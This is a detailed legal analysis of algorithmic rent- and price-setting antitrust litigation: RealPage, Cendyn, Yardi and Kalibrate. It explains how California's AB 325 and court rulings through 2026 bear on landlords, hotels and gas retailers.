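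The second concern points to a real gap. The ban on using other owners' nonpublic data to price a building does not cover data that a user has typed in. RealPage may not train its models on such data or pass it to other owners, but the ban does not clearly stop the software from using it for the landlord that entered it. The Justice Department had described a stricter result, in which recommendations would be based solely on an owner's own nonpublic data and public information. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the department told the court the settlement fully resolves the problem.

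### California's claims and the landlords' settlements

California did not join the federal settlement with RealPage. Fortune (2025) reported that none of the ten states then in the case had joined it. The National Association of Attorneys General now lists nine states in the case, omitting Washington, which has its own claims in the Tennessee litigation.

RealPage argues that the federal deal makes the states' claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. The states have asked the court to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. They have a fair argument, because the judgment gives enforcement power to the federal government. If the Justice Department ended the judgment after four years, California would have no order of its own to rely on.

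California has settled with two of the landlords. Greystar, the country's largest, agreed to pay the nine states $7 million. It also agreed to stop using outside software to price apartments unless it accepts a court-appointed monitor, according to Axios' *North Carolina reaches settlement with largest landlord over rent setting* (2025). LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay the same states $7 million in a settlement the court entered in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

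The Justice Department reached its own settlements with landlords. It proposed settlements with Cortland in January 2025 and LivCor in December 2025. Courthouse News reports that the court approved a settlement in March 2026 with Greystar, which it says manages more than 820,000 apartments. The department added a settlement with Willow Bridge in July 2026. *Feds Bust Rental Giants for Secret Price-Fixing Scheme*, from PRIA, a service that summarizes federal notices, also lists one with Pinnacle.

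Cortland's terms bar it from using certain confidential competitor data in its own pricing software (Federal Register notice, 2025). They go further than AB 325, which does not cover a tool that only one business uses.

The largest payments come from the class action in Tennessee. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators in late 2022, as Strupp (2026) recounts in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Rico (2025) reported that Greystar and 25 other companies agreed in October 2025 to pay more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar. A second group of settlements, worth more than $218 million, followed in May 2026, according to Monterose (2026) in *Renters Seek Approval For $218M In RealPage Landlord Deals*.

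On October 15, 2026, the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, totaling $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, published by Hausfeld, one of the renters' law firms. The class consists of people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 18, 2018, and November 21, 2025. They have until January 29, 2027, to file a claim. The settling defendants deny all wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

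These settlements limit what some states can recover. Crenshaw ruled in July 2026 that the attorneys general of Washington, three other states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's summary of the Tennessee case. California was not one of those states, but RealPage could make the same argument if California sought damages for renters who belong to the class. Crenshaw also refused to let states join talks over a possible further settlement but agreed to consider their objections to its terms, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

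### The old product under AB 325

Most of the conduct in these lawsuits took place before section 16729 took effect on January 1, 2026. Some may have continued briefly after that date, because the federal settlement gave RealPage 180 days to change most of its features. Counted from the filing date, that period ended in late May 2026. If RealPage kept an old feature until then, the settlement allowed it, but AB 325 already applied.

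RealPage's old product easily meets the definition of a common pricing algorithm because many landlords used it, it drew on their competitors' leases, and it recommended rents. Section 16729(a) could apply both to RealPage, which distributed the product, and to the landlords who used it. A plaintiff would still have to prove an unlawful agreement and show that the software was part of it.

One way to do this would be to prove that the landlords agreed with one another to follow the recommendations. Such an agreement would be price fixing, and probably per se illegal. Good evidence would be a record of a user meeting at which landlords assured one another that they were following the recommendations, or an email in which one landlord complained to RealPage that another was not.

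The other way would be to rely on the agreements to pool data, as the Justice Department did. The plaintiff would not need to prove that any landlord promised to charge a particular rent, and could easily show that the software was part of the agreement, because it worked by pooling the data. But a court would probably apply the rule of reason, so the plaintiff would have to prove harm in a local market. This would be difficult in a city where users of the software controlled 10 percent of comparable apartments, since tenants could easily rent elsewhere, but much easier where they controlled 70 percent.

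The coercion claim under section 16729(b) looks weaker. Asking a property manager to explain an override is a small burden. When an adviser appeals to the manager's superiors, the landlord still makes the decision. A plaintiff would need evidence of a real penalty, such as a higher fee or the loss of an important service. An owner that orders the management company it hired to follow the software is setting its own rents through an agent and is probably not coercing another business.

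### The changed product and what a California landlord may do

RealPage's changed product is probably still a common pricing algorithm, because AB 325 covers public competitor data and the settlement lets the software use rivals' advertised rents. The year-old leases used to train the models might also be enough to qualify it, if courts read "uses" broadly. Records from a building in another metropolitan area may not count, because an apartment in Sacramento hardly competes with one in San Diego.

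An unlawful agreement would be much harder to prove. Landlords may still supply confidential records knowing that their competitors do the same, but RealPage can use those records only in an aged and limited form. A plaintiff would probably need direct evidence that the landlords had an understanding about rents, or proof that the remaining exchange of data harms competition. Coercion by RealPage would also be harder to prove, because the settlement prohibits penalties for overriding a recommendation and rewards for accepting one. If RealPage imposed such a penalty, it could violate both the settlement and section 16729(b).

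Complying with the settlement is not a defense to a claim under AB 325. The settlement resolves the federal government's civil claims about RealPage's earlier conduct, and it does not bind California or its tenants. A court might still treat the new limits as evidence that RealPage and its customers were not trying to coordinate rents.

A California landlord may therefore subscribe to the software, run it on the landlord's own records and compare the results with advertised rents nearby. The landlord may also turn on auto-accept within limits it sets alone and require its staff to explain their overrides. The settlement expressly lets owners record those explanations in RealPage's products.

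It may also collect rents that competitors offer to the public. RealPage's settlement treats an asking price as public if the landlord gives it to anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter, which appears to allow some mystery shopping. In Willow Bridge's judgment, the Justice Department added that selling information by subscription does not by itself make it nonpublic. These definitions do not control AB 325, but information that any renter can get is weak evidence of a secret understanding.

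Exchanging confidential rents is much riskier. If two landlords exchange the rents their tenants actually pay by phone every Monday, and both enter the figures in the same software, they are using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to exchange information. That would violate section 16729(a) if the exchange unreasonably restrained trade. The gap that the American Antitrust Institute identified in the federal settlement would not protect them.

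Greystar and the other landlords with their own settlements face restrictions beyond those in AB 325. Local law can also be stricter than AB 325. Several California cities have banned some kinds of rent-setting software, and RealPage has challenged such bans in court.

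## Hotel software and Yardi: cases the vendors won

Landlords' pooled data was central to the RealPage cases. Plaintiffs who sued two other vendors, Cendyn and Yardi, often lost because they did not allege any pooling of confidential data or could not prove it. Cendyn's software recommends room rates to hotels, and Yardi, a California company, sells rent-setting software to landlords. The Third Circuit reversed one of Cendyn's wins on July 29, 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*

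The hotels in the Cendyn cases are in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, so AB 325 does not govern their rates. But California hotels could buy the same software, and the rulings help show what would happen if their guests sued.

### Gibson v. Cendyn: the Las Vegas complaint

Hotel guests on the Las Vegas Strip sued Cendyn and the operators of Caesars Palace, Wynn, Treasure Island and other large hotels. Each hotel continuously sent prices and occupancy figures to Cendyn's main product, GuestRev, which recommended new room prices at least once a day. A hotel could set GuestRev to "autopilot", which sent the recommended prices straight to its booking system. A companion product, RevCaster, collected competitors' public prices for use in GuestRev's recommendations. Cendyn advertised that users accepted 90 percent of those recommendations.

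The guests alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy in which the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software and follow its prices. As a fallback that did not require any understanding among the hotels, they argued that each hotel's software license was an agreement with Cendyn and that together the licenses had raised prices on the Strip.

Judge Miranda Du, of the federal court in Nevada, dismissed the suit twice, the second time for good in May 2024. Her first order rejected the alleged conspiracy among the hotels and her second rejected the fallback argument, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims* (2025). Du found the claims fatally defective because the guests had not plausibly alleged that confidential information passed from one hotel to another through the algorithm. The adoption dates did not suggest a joint plan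 either. Caesars began using the software in late 2004, Wynn in 2008 and Treasure Island by about 2010, and the complaint alleged that the Cosmopolitan and the Hard Rock were using it by 2014.

### The question the Ninth Circuit decided

The guests appealed both rulings but then abandoned the hub-and-spoke claim, so the Ninth Circuit never decided whether they had plausibly alleged an agreement among the hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025) held only that competitors' separate licenses for the same software, followed by higher prices, are not enough to require a rule-of-reason inquiry.

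Bea required a restraint on competition in the market where the guests had paid too much, which was hotel rooms on the Strip. A license restrains a hotel by obliging it to pay for the software, but that does not restrain competition for rooms. He warned that if any contract followed by higher prices were enough, a hotel might have to defend its room rates because it had hired a painter. The licenses did not oblige any hotel to accept a recommendation or stop it from buying other software, and he saw no effect on the hotels' incentive to compete. He gave the example of a research firm that tells many hotels that their guests like to sleep late after a night in the casino. Several hotels might start selling a later checkout, but each would still want to win guests from the others.

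The comparison to a research firm is imperfect because a hotel learns nothing about what its rivals will charge from knowing that guests sleep late. It might learn something from knowing that those rivals all receive recommendations from the same software. As in the two-seller market, that knowledge could make a hotel less afraid of being the only one to charge more. Bea accepted that hotels would lose their motive to compete on price if they knew that nobody would undercut them. But he thought this assurance would have to come from an agreement among the hotels, and the guests had dropped their claim that there was one.

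He left open two questions that could matter in other cases: whether his analysis would change if a vendor shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, and whether a hotel restrains trade when it gives a vendor binding control over its prices. The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in December 2025, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to review it on April 20, 2026, according to Law360.

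Bea also held that the licenses were not "vertical" agreements, meaning agreements between businesses at different levels of a supply chain. He compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, whose advice may affect a hotel's profits but is not an ingredient of a hotel room. Vendors can use this holding in California, where state courts still treat vertical price fixing as per se illegal. But the Cartwright Act defines a trust broadly enough that a California judge does not have to fit a license into the federal categories.

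If the Palm Springs hotels used GuestRev with competitors' public prices, GuestRev would be a common pricing algorithm, but the hotels' separate licenses would still not violate section 16729(a). Under the coercion clause, the guests' lawyers might have something new to investigate. Only managers with "override permissions" could reject a GuestRev price, and the Las Vegas complaint did not explain who held those permissions or how to get them. If Cendyn, rather than the hotel, withheld them to make the hotel charge the recommended rate, that could be coercion.

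### Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars: from dismissal to reversal

Guests of Atlantic City casino hotels, including Caesars, the Borgata and the Hard Rock, sued over the same software. Judge Karen Williams dismissed their complaint on September 30, 2024, largely following Du. In her view, the complaint did not adequately allege an agreement among the hotels themselves. They had signed up at different times over 14 years, and each kept the final say over its rates. Williams also found no allegation that Cendyn had "pooled or otherwise commingled" their data.

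The California Senate Judiciary Committee had described the cases that Du and Williams dismissed as being about public data. That description was imprecise even then, because the guests in both cases alleged that hotels gave Cendyn nonpublic data. The parties disputed whether Cendyn used one hotel's data to price another's rooms.

Judge Theodore McKee, writing for the Third Circuit, disagreed with Williams on the data, the overrides and the dates. The guests had alleged that the software analyzed each hotel's current, nonpublic prices and occupancy together with the same data from its competitors, that Cendyn promoted this as a benefit of everyone using the software, and that each hotel knew the others were contributing data. Williams had wanted more detail about how the algorithm did this. McKee thought that was unreasonable because outsiders can hardly explain a proprietary program before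 discovery.

Everyone accepted that the hotels could reject a recommendation. But according to the complaint, Cendyn reserved these overrides for "need and extreme circumstances", scored each hotel on how often it used them, and reported that its clients charged the recommended rate 90 percent of the time. McKee relied on the old rule that agreeing on prices is price fixing, even if the conspirators don't always keep to the agreement. He acknowledged that the claim might have failed if the hotels had routinely charged other rates.

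The guests dated the conspiracy from mid-2018, when all of the hotels were using the software, rather than from when each hotel signed up. The parallel conduct they alleged was thus the hotels' continued use of the software and the movement of their rates. McKee added that a program that learns from new data may become a means of collusion only after enough competitors have joined. This weakens staggered adoption as a defense, but the dates still matter because a hotel that signed up in 2004 was not joining a plan from 2018. The guests must therefore explain how the understanding arose later. Their best allegation on this point is that Cendyn led discussions with industry executives, including people from the defendant hotels, about how to avoid price wars.

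McKee's argument about the hotels' economic interests was weaker. In 2022 the hotels together rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them, so their room revenue rose by about 19 percent. McKee could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. He reasoned that casino hotels have a special reason to fill their rooms, because guests also gamble, and that they would keep rates high as occupancy fell only if they knew their rivals would too.

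Other explanations include inflation and the pandemic that came between those two years. The combined figures also do not show whether any one hotel would have earned more by cutting its rates while the others held theirs, which the guests need to show. The Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, did not fit the pattern, since its prices followed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose. These are good arguments for a later stage, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint has to read it in the plaintiffs' favor.

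The Third Circuit also denied that it was outlawing shared software. An outside group had asked in an amicus brief whether gas stations break the law by using the same spreadsheet formula. McKee answered that the hotels had allegedly done much more by contributing confidential data and following the resulting prices, confident that nobody would undercut them. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) emphasizes that the court did not find that Cendyn's software actually worked this way.

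This was the first time a federal appeals court had let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) nevertheless describes the two appellate decisions as largely reconcilable. That seems right, because the courts considered different claims, supported by different allegations about the same vendor's software.

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
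|---|---|---|
| Agreement at issue on appeal | Each hotel's license with Cendyn | An agreement among the hotels |
| Hotels' confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn pooled it | Allegedly pooled in real time |
| Overriding a price | Required permissions that the complaint did not explain | Allegedly for extreme circumstances only, and scored |
| Alleged acceptance rate | 90 percent | 90 percent |
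| Adoption | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |

If Cendyn pooled the hotels' data, the Las Vegas guests left out their strongest allegation. Otherwise, Cendyn may win the Atlantic City case, as Yardi won a case in California.

### Mach v. Yardi: what the source code showed

Victor Mach and Chelsea Stephney sued Yardi and several landlords and property managers in Alameda County Superior Court in February 2024 over Yardi's Revenue IQ software, formerly called RENTmaximizer. They claimed violations of the Cartwright Act and the state's unfair competition law, with the unfair competition claim depending on the antitrust claims. The renters alleged a "give to get" deal, in which landlords supplied confidential rents and occupancy figures knowing that Yardi would use them to price competitors' apartments. Judge Michael Markman overruled the defendants' demurrer, so the case proceeded to discovery.

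The parties agreed to address first whether Revenue IQ used one customer's pricing data to make recommendations to another. Yardi handed over its source code, and experts examined it. On October 6, 2025, Markman granted summary judgment to Yardi and the two other defendants that had asked for it. The clerk served the final judgment on October 20, which Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) gives as the date of the ruling.

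Landlords entered their rents into Yardi's system, but the code could not use those rents to calculate a recommendation for another landlord. Revenue IQ could use prices from comparable buildings that the user chose, typically three to five for each type of apartment. Those prices came from Yardi's databases, and Yardi's agents gathered some of them by phoning landlords and pretending to be looking for an apartment.

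The renters cited these calls as evidence that Yardi collected competitors' prices. Markman agreed that information can be both public and commercially sensitive, but he thought the calls were evidence against the alleged deal. If landlords had agreed to give Yardi their rents for use in pricing one another's apartments, Yardi would not have needed to trick them into revealing those rents over the phone.

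A less straightforward feature was an optional rule that predicted how many apartments a building would have available in 30 days by applying nationwide trends to the building's own records. Those trends reflected prices, among many other things. Markman described them as aggregated system data without explaining whose records they came from, but he found no evidence that Revenue IQ used landlords' confidential data to set rents for other landlords.

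The renters then changed their theory, arguing that it did not matter what data the software used because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common algorithm and beat the market. Markman rejected this because there was no evidence that the landlords had agreed with each other, relying on *Gibson* for the point that competitors may buy advice from the same company. He added that the new theory would probably fall under the rule of reason. The renters would then have to prove market power across all rental housing in California, which he expected to be exceptionally difficult.

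The decision is strong evidence about Revenue IQ's data but weaker on the landlords' conduct. The first phase of discovery concerned the software, so it was unlikely to uncover a private promise between two property managers. Yardi (2025) claimed more than the ruling supports when it said it had proved that its software "cannot be a vehicle for unlawful price fixing". Landlords could still agree to charge whatever Revenue IQ recommended, even if the software used only public prices. Markman quoted *Gibson* on this possibility.

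AB 325 would probably not have changed the result. Revenue IQ is likely to count as a common pricing algorithm, because the definition covers public competitor data and the software can use rents from comparable buildings. The renters would therefore not have had to argue about whether the rents were confidential. But they would still have had to prove an unlawful agreement under section 16729(a), and Markman found no evidence of one.

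### Duffy v. Yardi: the same software in federal court

McKenna Duffy, a renter in Washington State, had sued Yardi over the same software in September 2023. According to Multifamily Dive, the defendants argued that ten property managers had independently decided to use one vendor's product. On December 4, 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik of the federal court in Seattle refused to dismiss the case. He treated the alleged scheme as per se illegal. Holland & Knight (2024) called this a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion, which include Crenshaw's ruling in the RealPage litigation.

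Lasnik relied on *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 U.S. Supreme Court decision that competitors can conspire by accepting an invitation to join a common plan. The renters alleged that the landlords had agreed among themselves to give Yardi their rental information, use its software and follow its recommendations, with a shared understanding that rents would be above competitive levels. Lasnik found this plausible even though the landlords had not met as a group. A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024) summarizes the ruling as holding that collusion through an algorithm can be classic price fixing.

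Lasnik's ruling is consistent with the judgment in *Mach*. Lasnik had to assume at that stage that the landlords had pooled their data, while Markman had evidence that the software could not use the data as the renters claimed. Markman had earlier overruled the demurrer in *Mach* on grounds similar to Lasnik's.

In November 2025 Yardi offered the same defense in Seattle, telling Lasnik that its source code confirmed the software does not rely on competitors' confidential data (Dixon, *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*, 2025). The renters were opposing Yardi's motion for summary judgment in March 2026 (Law360, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*). Later that month Lasnik dismissed ten out-of-state defendants because his court had no jurisdiction over them (Bloomberg Government, *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties*, 2026). Yardi and the defendants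 with ties to Washington stayed in the case, according to Multifamily Dive. Hagens Berman, the renters' law firm, still listed the suit as active in June 2026.

### Cases lost on the pleadings and cases lost on the evidence

Section 16756.1, AB 325's pleading rule, would not have helped Mach and Stephney. Their complaint survived a demurrer under the older rules, and they lost at summary judgment, which *Aguilar* still governs.

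The rule could have helped the Atlantic City guests if they had sued in a California state court. Their complaint described pooled confidential data and hotels that nearly always followed the resulting prices. A judge applying section 16756.1 should let such a case proceed to discovery, even if each hotel might have acted alone. The guests waited 22 months for the Third Circuit to reach that result under the federal standard, which McKee read fairly generously. His reading does not bind federal judges in California, so guests in Palm Springs would still have good reason to prefer state court.

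The Las Vegas guests' hub-and-spoke claim might have done better in state court too, but it would probably still have failed. Du thought an agreement among the hotels was conceivable but not plausible, and section 16756.1 also requires plausibility. The guests had not alleged pooling, and the hotels had adopted the software over about a decade. And hotels may accept 90 percent of a tool's recommendations because the recommendations are good.

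An easier pleading standard would not have helped the guests' fallback argument. Nobody disputed that the hotels had signed licenses. The guests lost because Bea held that the licenses did not restrain competition for hotel rooms.

If section 16756.1 lets more complaints through, more California cases may be decided the way *Mach* was. Yardi avoided much of the cost of discovery by starting with its source code, and it won 20 months after the renters sued. The same approach would give plaintiffs some of their best evidence if a vendor's code does pool its customers' confidential data.

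## Kalibrate and California gas stations

On November 21, 2025, six weeks before AB 325 took effect, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight wrote to the gasoline industry about the law. The division is an independent watchdog within the California Energy Commission. Its letter quoted the definition of a common pricing algorithm, both prohibitions and the new pleading standard, and warned that the law might affect the recipients' pricing practices. It did not accuse anyone or name any software. Seven months later, three drivers sued the software company Kalibrate and some of California's largest fuel retailers in one of the first lawsuits to invoke AB 325.

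Between those events, the division subpoenaed some gas stations, but apparently for a different reason. Fuel prices had jumped after the war with Iran began. Tai Milder, the division's director, told an Assembly committee on May 5, 2026, that some stations with unusually high prices had refused to cooperate, according to Transport Topics' *California Fuel Watchdog Subpoenas Gas Stations Over Prices*. The high-priced stations all sold major brands, and some cut their prices by 50 cents a gallon or more after the division contacted them.

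Milder (2026) explained in *The Iran Conflict and Impacts on Transportation Fuel Prices in California*, a set of slides for a June hearing, that the division was focusing on the most expensive 1 percent of stations, mostly Chevron and Shell. It wanted to know whether the suppliers or the stations were responsible for the increases. Neither Chevron nor Shell is a defendant in the drivers' suit, and Milder covered pricing algorithms on a separate slide. The subpoenas are not evidence that the state was investigating Kalibrate, although news reports often mention them alongside the lawsuit.

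### Casciani v. Knowledge Support Systems

Three private drivers, Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman and Crystal Turnbough, sued in federal court in Sacramento on June 22, 2026. The defendants include Knowledge Support Systems, the American company that does business as Kalibrate and has a British parent, as well as Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven, Circle K, Walmart, Albertsons and EG America, which owns the Quik Stop chain. The state is not a party, although S&P Global reported in one article both that the state had sued and that motorists had.

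In *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, the drivers' lawyer, Economides, accuses the defendants of violating section 16729(a), the Cartwright Act's older ban on trusts, and the state's unfair competition law. The drivers seek triple damages for everyone who has bought gasoline since June 22, 2022, at a defendant's California station while it was using Kalibrate's software.

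The drivers made no federal claims, so they could have sued in a California court, where section 16756.1 clearly applies. They probably gave up little by suing in federal court instead. None of the named defendants is a California company, and they could almost certainly have moved such a large class action to federal court. The federal judge will probably apply the federal pleading standard.

### From sales data to the price on the sign

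Economides alleges that each retailer supplies Kalibrate with its past and forecast costs, sales volumes and margins. Kalibrate combines these with competitors' prices, surveys, other companies' reports and location data from drivers' phones.

The software then estimates demand elasticity, which here means how many gallons a station would lose to its neighbors if it charged slightly more. The neighbors' prices are visible from the road, but their sales volumes are normally confidential. Economides alleges that Kalibrate uses both, and that its software also predicts how rivals will respond to a price change.

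A hypothetical station shows why that prediction is valuable. It sells 30,000 gallons a week at a margin of 40 cents, earning $12,000. If it raises its price by 10 cents and the station across the road does not, it loses a quarter of its sales and earns $11,250, or $750 less. If the other station follows, it loses only 3 percent of its sales and earns $14,550, or $2,550 more. The increase is therefore worth trying if the chance that the rival will follow is above about 23 percent. A manager has to guess at that chance, but software can estimate it from records of how the rival responded to hundreds of earlier changes. If the same software also sets the rival's price, the uncertainty could largely disappear.

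Kalibrate's software connects to a station's pumps and signs and can change prices without anyone's approval, though users can override it. A company diagram shows the software making 80 percent of changes automatically and sending 20 percent of sites to a person for review. Elsewhere, Kalibrate advertises that users leave as many as 90 percent of their pricing decisions to the software.

The most striking allegation concerns "restorations", in which nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices sharply at about the same time. Kalibrate's software has a menu for market-wide price changes, with options to "initiate change" and "follow restoration". Economides alleges that customers use this feature to raise prices jointly, but the menu does not prove an agreement. The station owner in Ohlhausen's desert town tried to start a restoration every Monday, and his two rivals could lawfully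 have followed him. The feature would be much more incriminating if it showed rivals an increase before the new price appeared on the sign, or showed the station that went first who would follow. Economides does not explain whether it does either.

He also quotes a brochure in which Kalibrate described a strategy that would reduce a station's sales by 2.2 percent and raise its profit by $587 a week. He calls this stark evidence of an anticompetitive effect. The evidence is weaker than that, because a station that had been charging less than its own most profitable price would get the same result by raising its price, without any help from its rivals. The hypothetical station would need to charge only about 3 cents more a gallon to earn the extra $587 on 2.2 percent fewer gallons.

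### 1,700 stations and $134 million a cent

The defendants run or license more than 1,700 stations in California, about 10 percent of the state's total, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices* (2026). The number that use Kalibrate could be much lower. More than 1,000 of the stations are Marathon's ARCO stations, but Economides alleges only that Marathon has been using the software at "hundreds" of locations. He explains that Kalibrate keeps most of its customers' names and locations confidential.

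In the local markets he lists, the defendants control from 26 percent of stations in Redwood City to 41 percent in Lodi. In Victorville they control 17 of 52. These are shares of stations, not gallons sold, so they understate the defendants' share of sales wherever their stations sell more gas than average.

The figure of $134 million a year assumes an extra cent on each of the roughly 13.4 billion gallons of gasoline Californians buy annually. But the drivers are suing only over purchases at the defendants' stations. If those stations account for a tenth of sales, an extra cent there costs drivers about $13 million a year, and the alleged average overcharge of 6 cents costs them about $80 million. The "multi-billion dollar drain" on the state that Economides describes would require other stations to have raised their prices too. He argues that they did, but people who bought only from those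 other stations are not in the proposed class.

Press reports differ on the size of the alleged overcharge. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the drivers alleged increases of up to 22 cents a gallon for gasoline and 33 cents for diesel, and Transport Topics' *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices* gave the same figures. Neither number is in the complaint. Economides puts the average overcharge for gasoline at roughly 6 cents, rising to as much as 30 cents where a high proportion of stations use the software. Rico's (2026) *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* reported those figures correctly. The diesel figure is also inconsistent with the suit, because the proposed class consists of gasoline buyers and Economides argues that diesel is in a separate market.

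Economides extrapolated the complaint's figures from a study of German gas stations, so they are not measurements of California prices either. Milder converted the same study's average to about 35 cents a gallon. The complaint's upper figure, 30 cents, also depends on the price of gasoline. Economides equates it with a 4.5 percent increase, which implies a price of about $6.67 a gallon. At $4.50 a gallon, the same percentage would be about 20 cents.

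The direct evidence from California is limited. The price at one Albertsons station rose 3 to 4 cents soon after it adopted the software. ARCO's retail margin rose from about 37 cents a gallon in 2021 to as much as 67 cents in 2022, but Marathon had licensed the software since at least 2020, and Economides attributes part of the increase to a wider change in strategy. TravelCenters, a truck stop chain that BP owns, told investors that the software had raised its margins by more than $1 a gallon at certain sites. Economides does not say whether any of those sites were in California or whether the fuel was gasoline.

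The defendants can also point out that some of them charge low prices. By Milder's figures, "hypermart" stations, a category that normally includes Walmart and Sam's Club, charged an average of $5.64 in the last week of May 2026, while Chevron stations charged $6.34. The lower prices don't refute the claim, since a discount station may still charge more than it would have without the software. To show that, the drivers will need a careful comparison with similar stations that did not use it.

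### Separate copies and public prices

Kalibrate did not respond to reporters' requests for comment on the suit, but according to Economides, it has answered earlier inquiries by saying that its software's pricing for each customer is "exclusively based on data entered by that individual customer". Suppose this is true, and each retailer also has a separate copy of the AI, with no data passing between copies.

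The retailers would probably still be using a common pricing algorithm. Two businesses can share a "methodology" without sharing a computer or any data.

Kalibrate's best reply would be that copies trained on different records are no longer the same methodology. After a year, Circle K's copy might recommend a price cut where Walmart's would recommend an increase. Kalibrate could also cite Aguiar-Curry's commitment to keep "bespoke algorithms" outside the definition. This argument would be strong if Kalibrate had built a different model for each retailer, but it is weaker if every copy uses the same method to estimate demand and choose a price, and differs only in the numbers it has learned.

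The software could use competitor data even if it kept each customer's data separate. A retailer can enter rivals' prices that its staff have read off signs or that it has bought from a price-reporting service. AB 325 has no exemption for public prices, so these entries count as competitor data. A fuel-pricing tool would also be of little use if it didn't take nearby stations' prices into account.

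Kalibrate will therefore have trouble showing that it falls outside the definition, but its defense could still defeat the claim that the retailers agreed with one another. If no retailer's confidential figures affect another's price, the drivers lose their best evidence of an agreement.

### What could show an agreement

Economides alleges that the retailers conspired with one another and that each retailer's contract with Kalibrate is itself an unlawful trust. The second claim resembles the fallback argument that failed in *Gibson*, but *Gibson* interpreted the Sherman Act, and Economides relies on the Cartwright Act's broader language about combining "capital, skill or acts". He also draws on questions that Bea left open, alleging that Kalibrate shares customers' confidential data with their competitors and that retailers have surrendered control of their prices. The allegation about control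 is weaker because he concedes that retailers can override the software, at least in theory.

His strongest allegation of a conspiracy among the retailers concerns Kalibrate's sales demonstrations. He says the company showed potential customers competing stations' confidential sales volumes and offered them access to this data if they signed up. A retailer that saw this and then supplied its own figures would have had good reason to expect its rivals to benefit from them. Judge Crenshaw considered similar knowledge the best evidence against the landlords in the RealPage litigation. Kalibrate might answer that the volumes were its own estimates rather than figures from customers' records.

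Much of the marketing material is weaker evidence. Kalibrate's claim to collect data from more than 6,000 sources may refer partly to its other products, which include data and advice on where to open stores. Its warning against a "race to the bottom" comes from a passage about supermarkets cutting prices on the "forecourt", which seems written for British retailers. Kalibrate also told customers that their competitors "look to you to set the prices". This describes stations following a price leader, which is lawful if each station decides alone.

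Economides argues that no retailer would give its sales figures to a company that also sets its rivals' prices unless it expected those rivals not to undercut it. But a retailer might share them to get better forecasts, especially if it believed Kalibrate's assurance that it uses each customer's data only for that customer. The assurance helps the retailers even if it is false, because a retailer that relied on it did not knowingly pool its data with its rivals' data.

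The drivers must also explain how each retailer knew which of its local rivals used the software. Kalibrate advertises that it sets prices for eight of the ten largest U.S. fuel retailers, so a large chain could assume that some of its competitors were customers. But Economides says he cannot identify other retailers to sue because Kalibrate keeps most of its customers secret. If a lawyer looking for these customers could not identify them, a competing chain may not have known who they were either.

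The retailers adopted the software over many years. Economides dates Albertsons' use to 2009 at the latest, Marathon's and EG America's to 2020, Speedway's to 2021, TravelCenters' to 2023, and Walmart's and Circle K's to 2025. The drivers could use Judge McKee's reasoning in the Atlantic City case that a program may become a means of collusion only after enough competitors have joined, but they would then have to say when that happened in Lodi or Victorville.

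A federal judge could reasonably decide a motion to dismiss either way. The allegations about confidential data make the complaint stronger than the one in *Gibson*, but it has less detail than the Atlantic City complaint about how the retailers reached an understanding. If the case proceeds, Kalibrate could offer its source code for inspection first, as Yardi did.

### Local market power

Economides asks the court to treat the alleged scheme as per se illegal. If the court applies the rule of reason instead, the drivers will have to prove harm in particular local markets, and the defendants' shares are modest. Other companies own almost 60 percent of the stations in Lodi and almost 75 percent in Redwood City. If those stations keep their prices down, drivers can go there.

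Economides argues that when several competitors use the software, the other stations raise their prices too. That is plausible, since a station can usually charge more when its rivals do. But he would need price data to prove it, including evidence that prices rose more in areas where more stations used Kalibrate.

His market boundaries may also be a problem. He says stations compete over distances of a few blocks to a few miles, but his Victorville market has 52 stations, and the nearest station outside it is a 25-minute drive from the center. If the real markets are smaller, the defendants may control most of the stations at one freeway exit and none at the next.

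### Franchised stations

Many of the stations belong to franchisees. Economides alleges that Marathon, BP, TravelCenters and Circle K control how their franchisees adopt and use the software. This helps him hold the large companies responsible for prices at stations they don't run.

The same allegation could support a coercion claim under section 16729(b), but the drivers' Cartwright Act count cites only section 16729(a). Requiring a franchisee to install a pricing tool is not normally enough for a coercion claim, but Kalibrate's software can send its price straight to the pump. A franchisor that required automatic pricing and punished overrides would be forcing the franchisee to adopt the price as well as the tool. The drivers would need evidence of such penalties, and Economides does not describe any.

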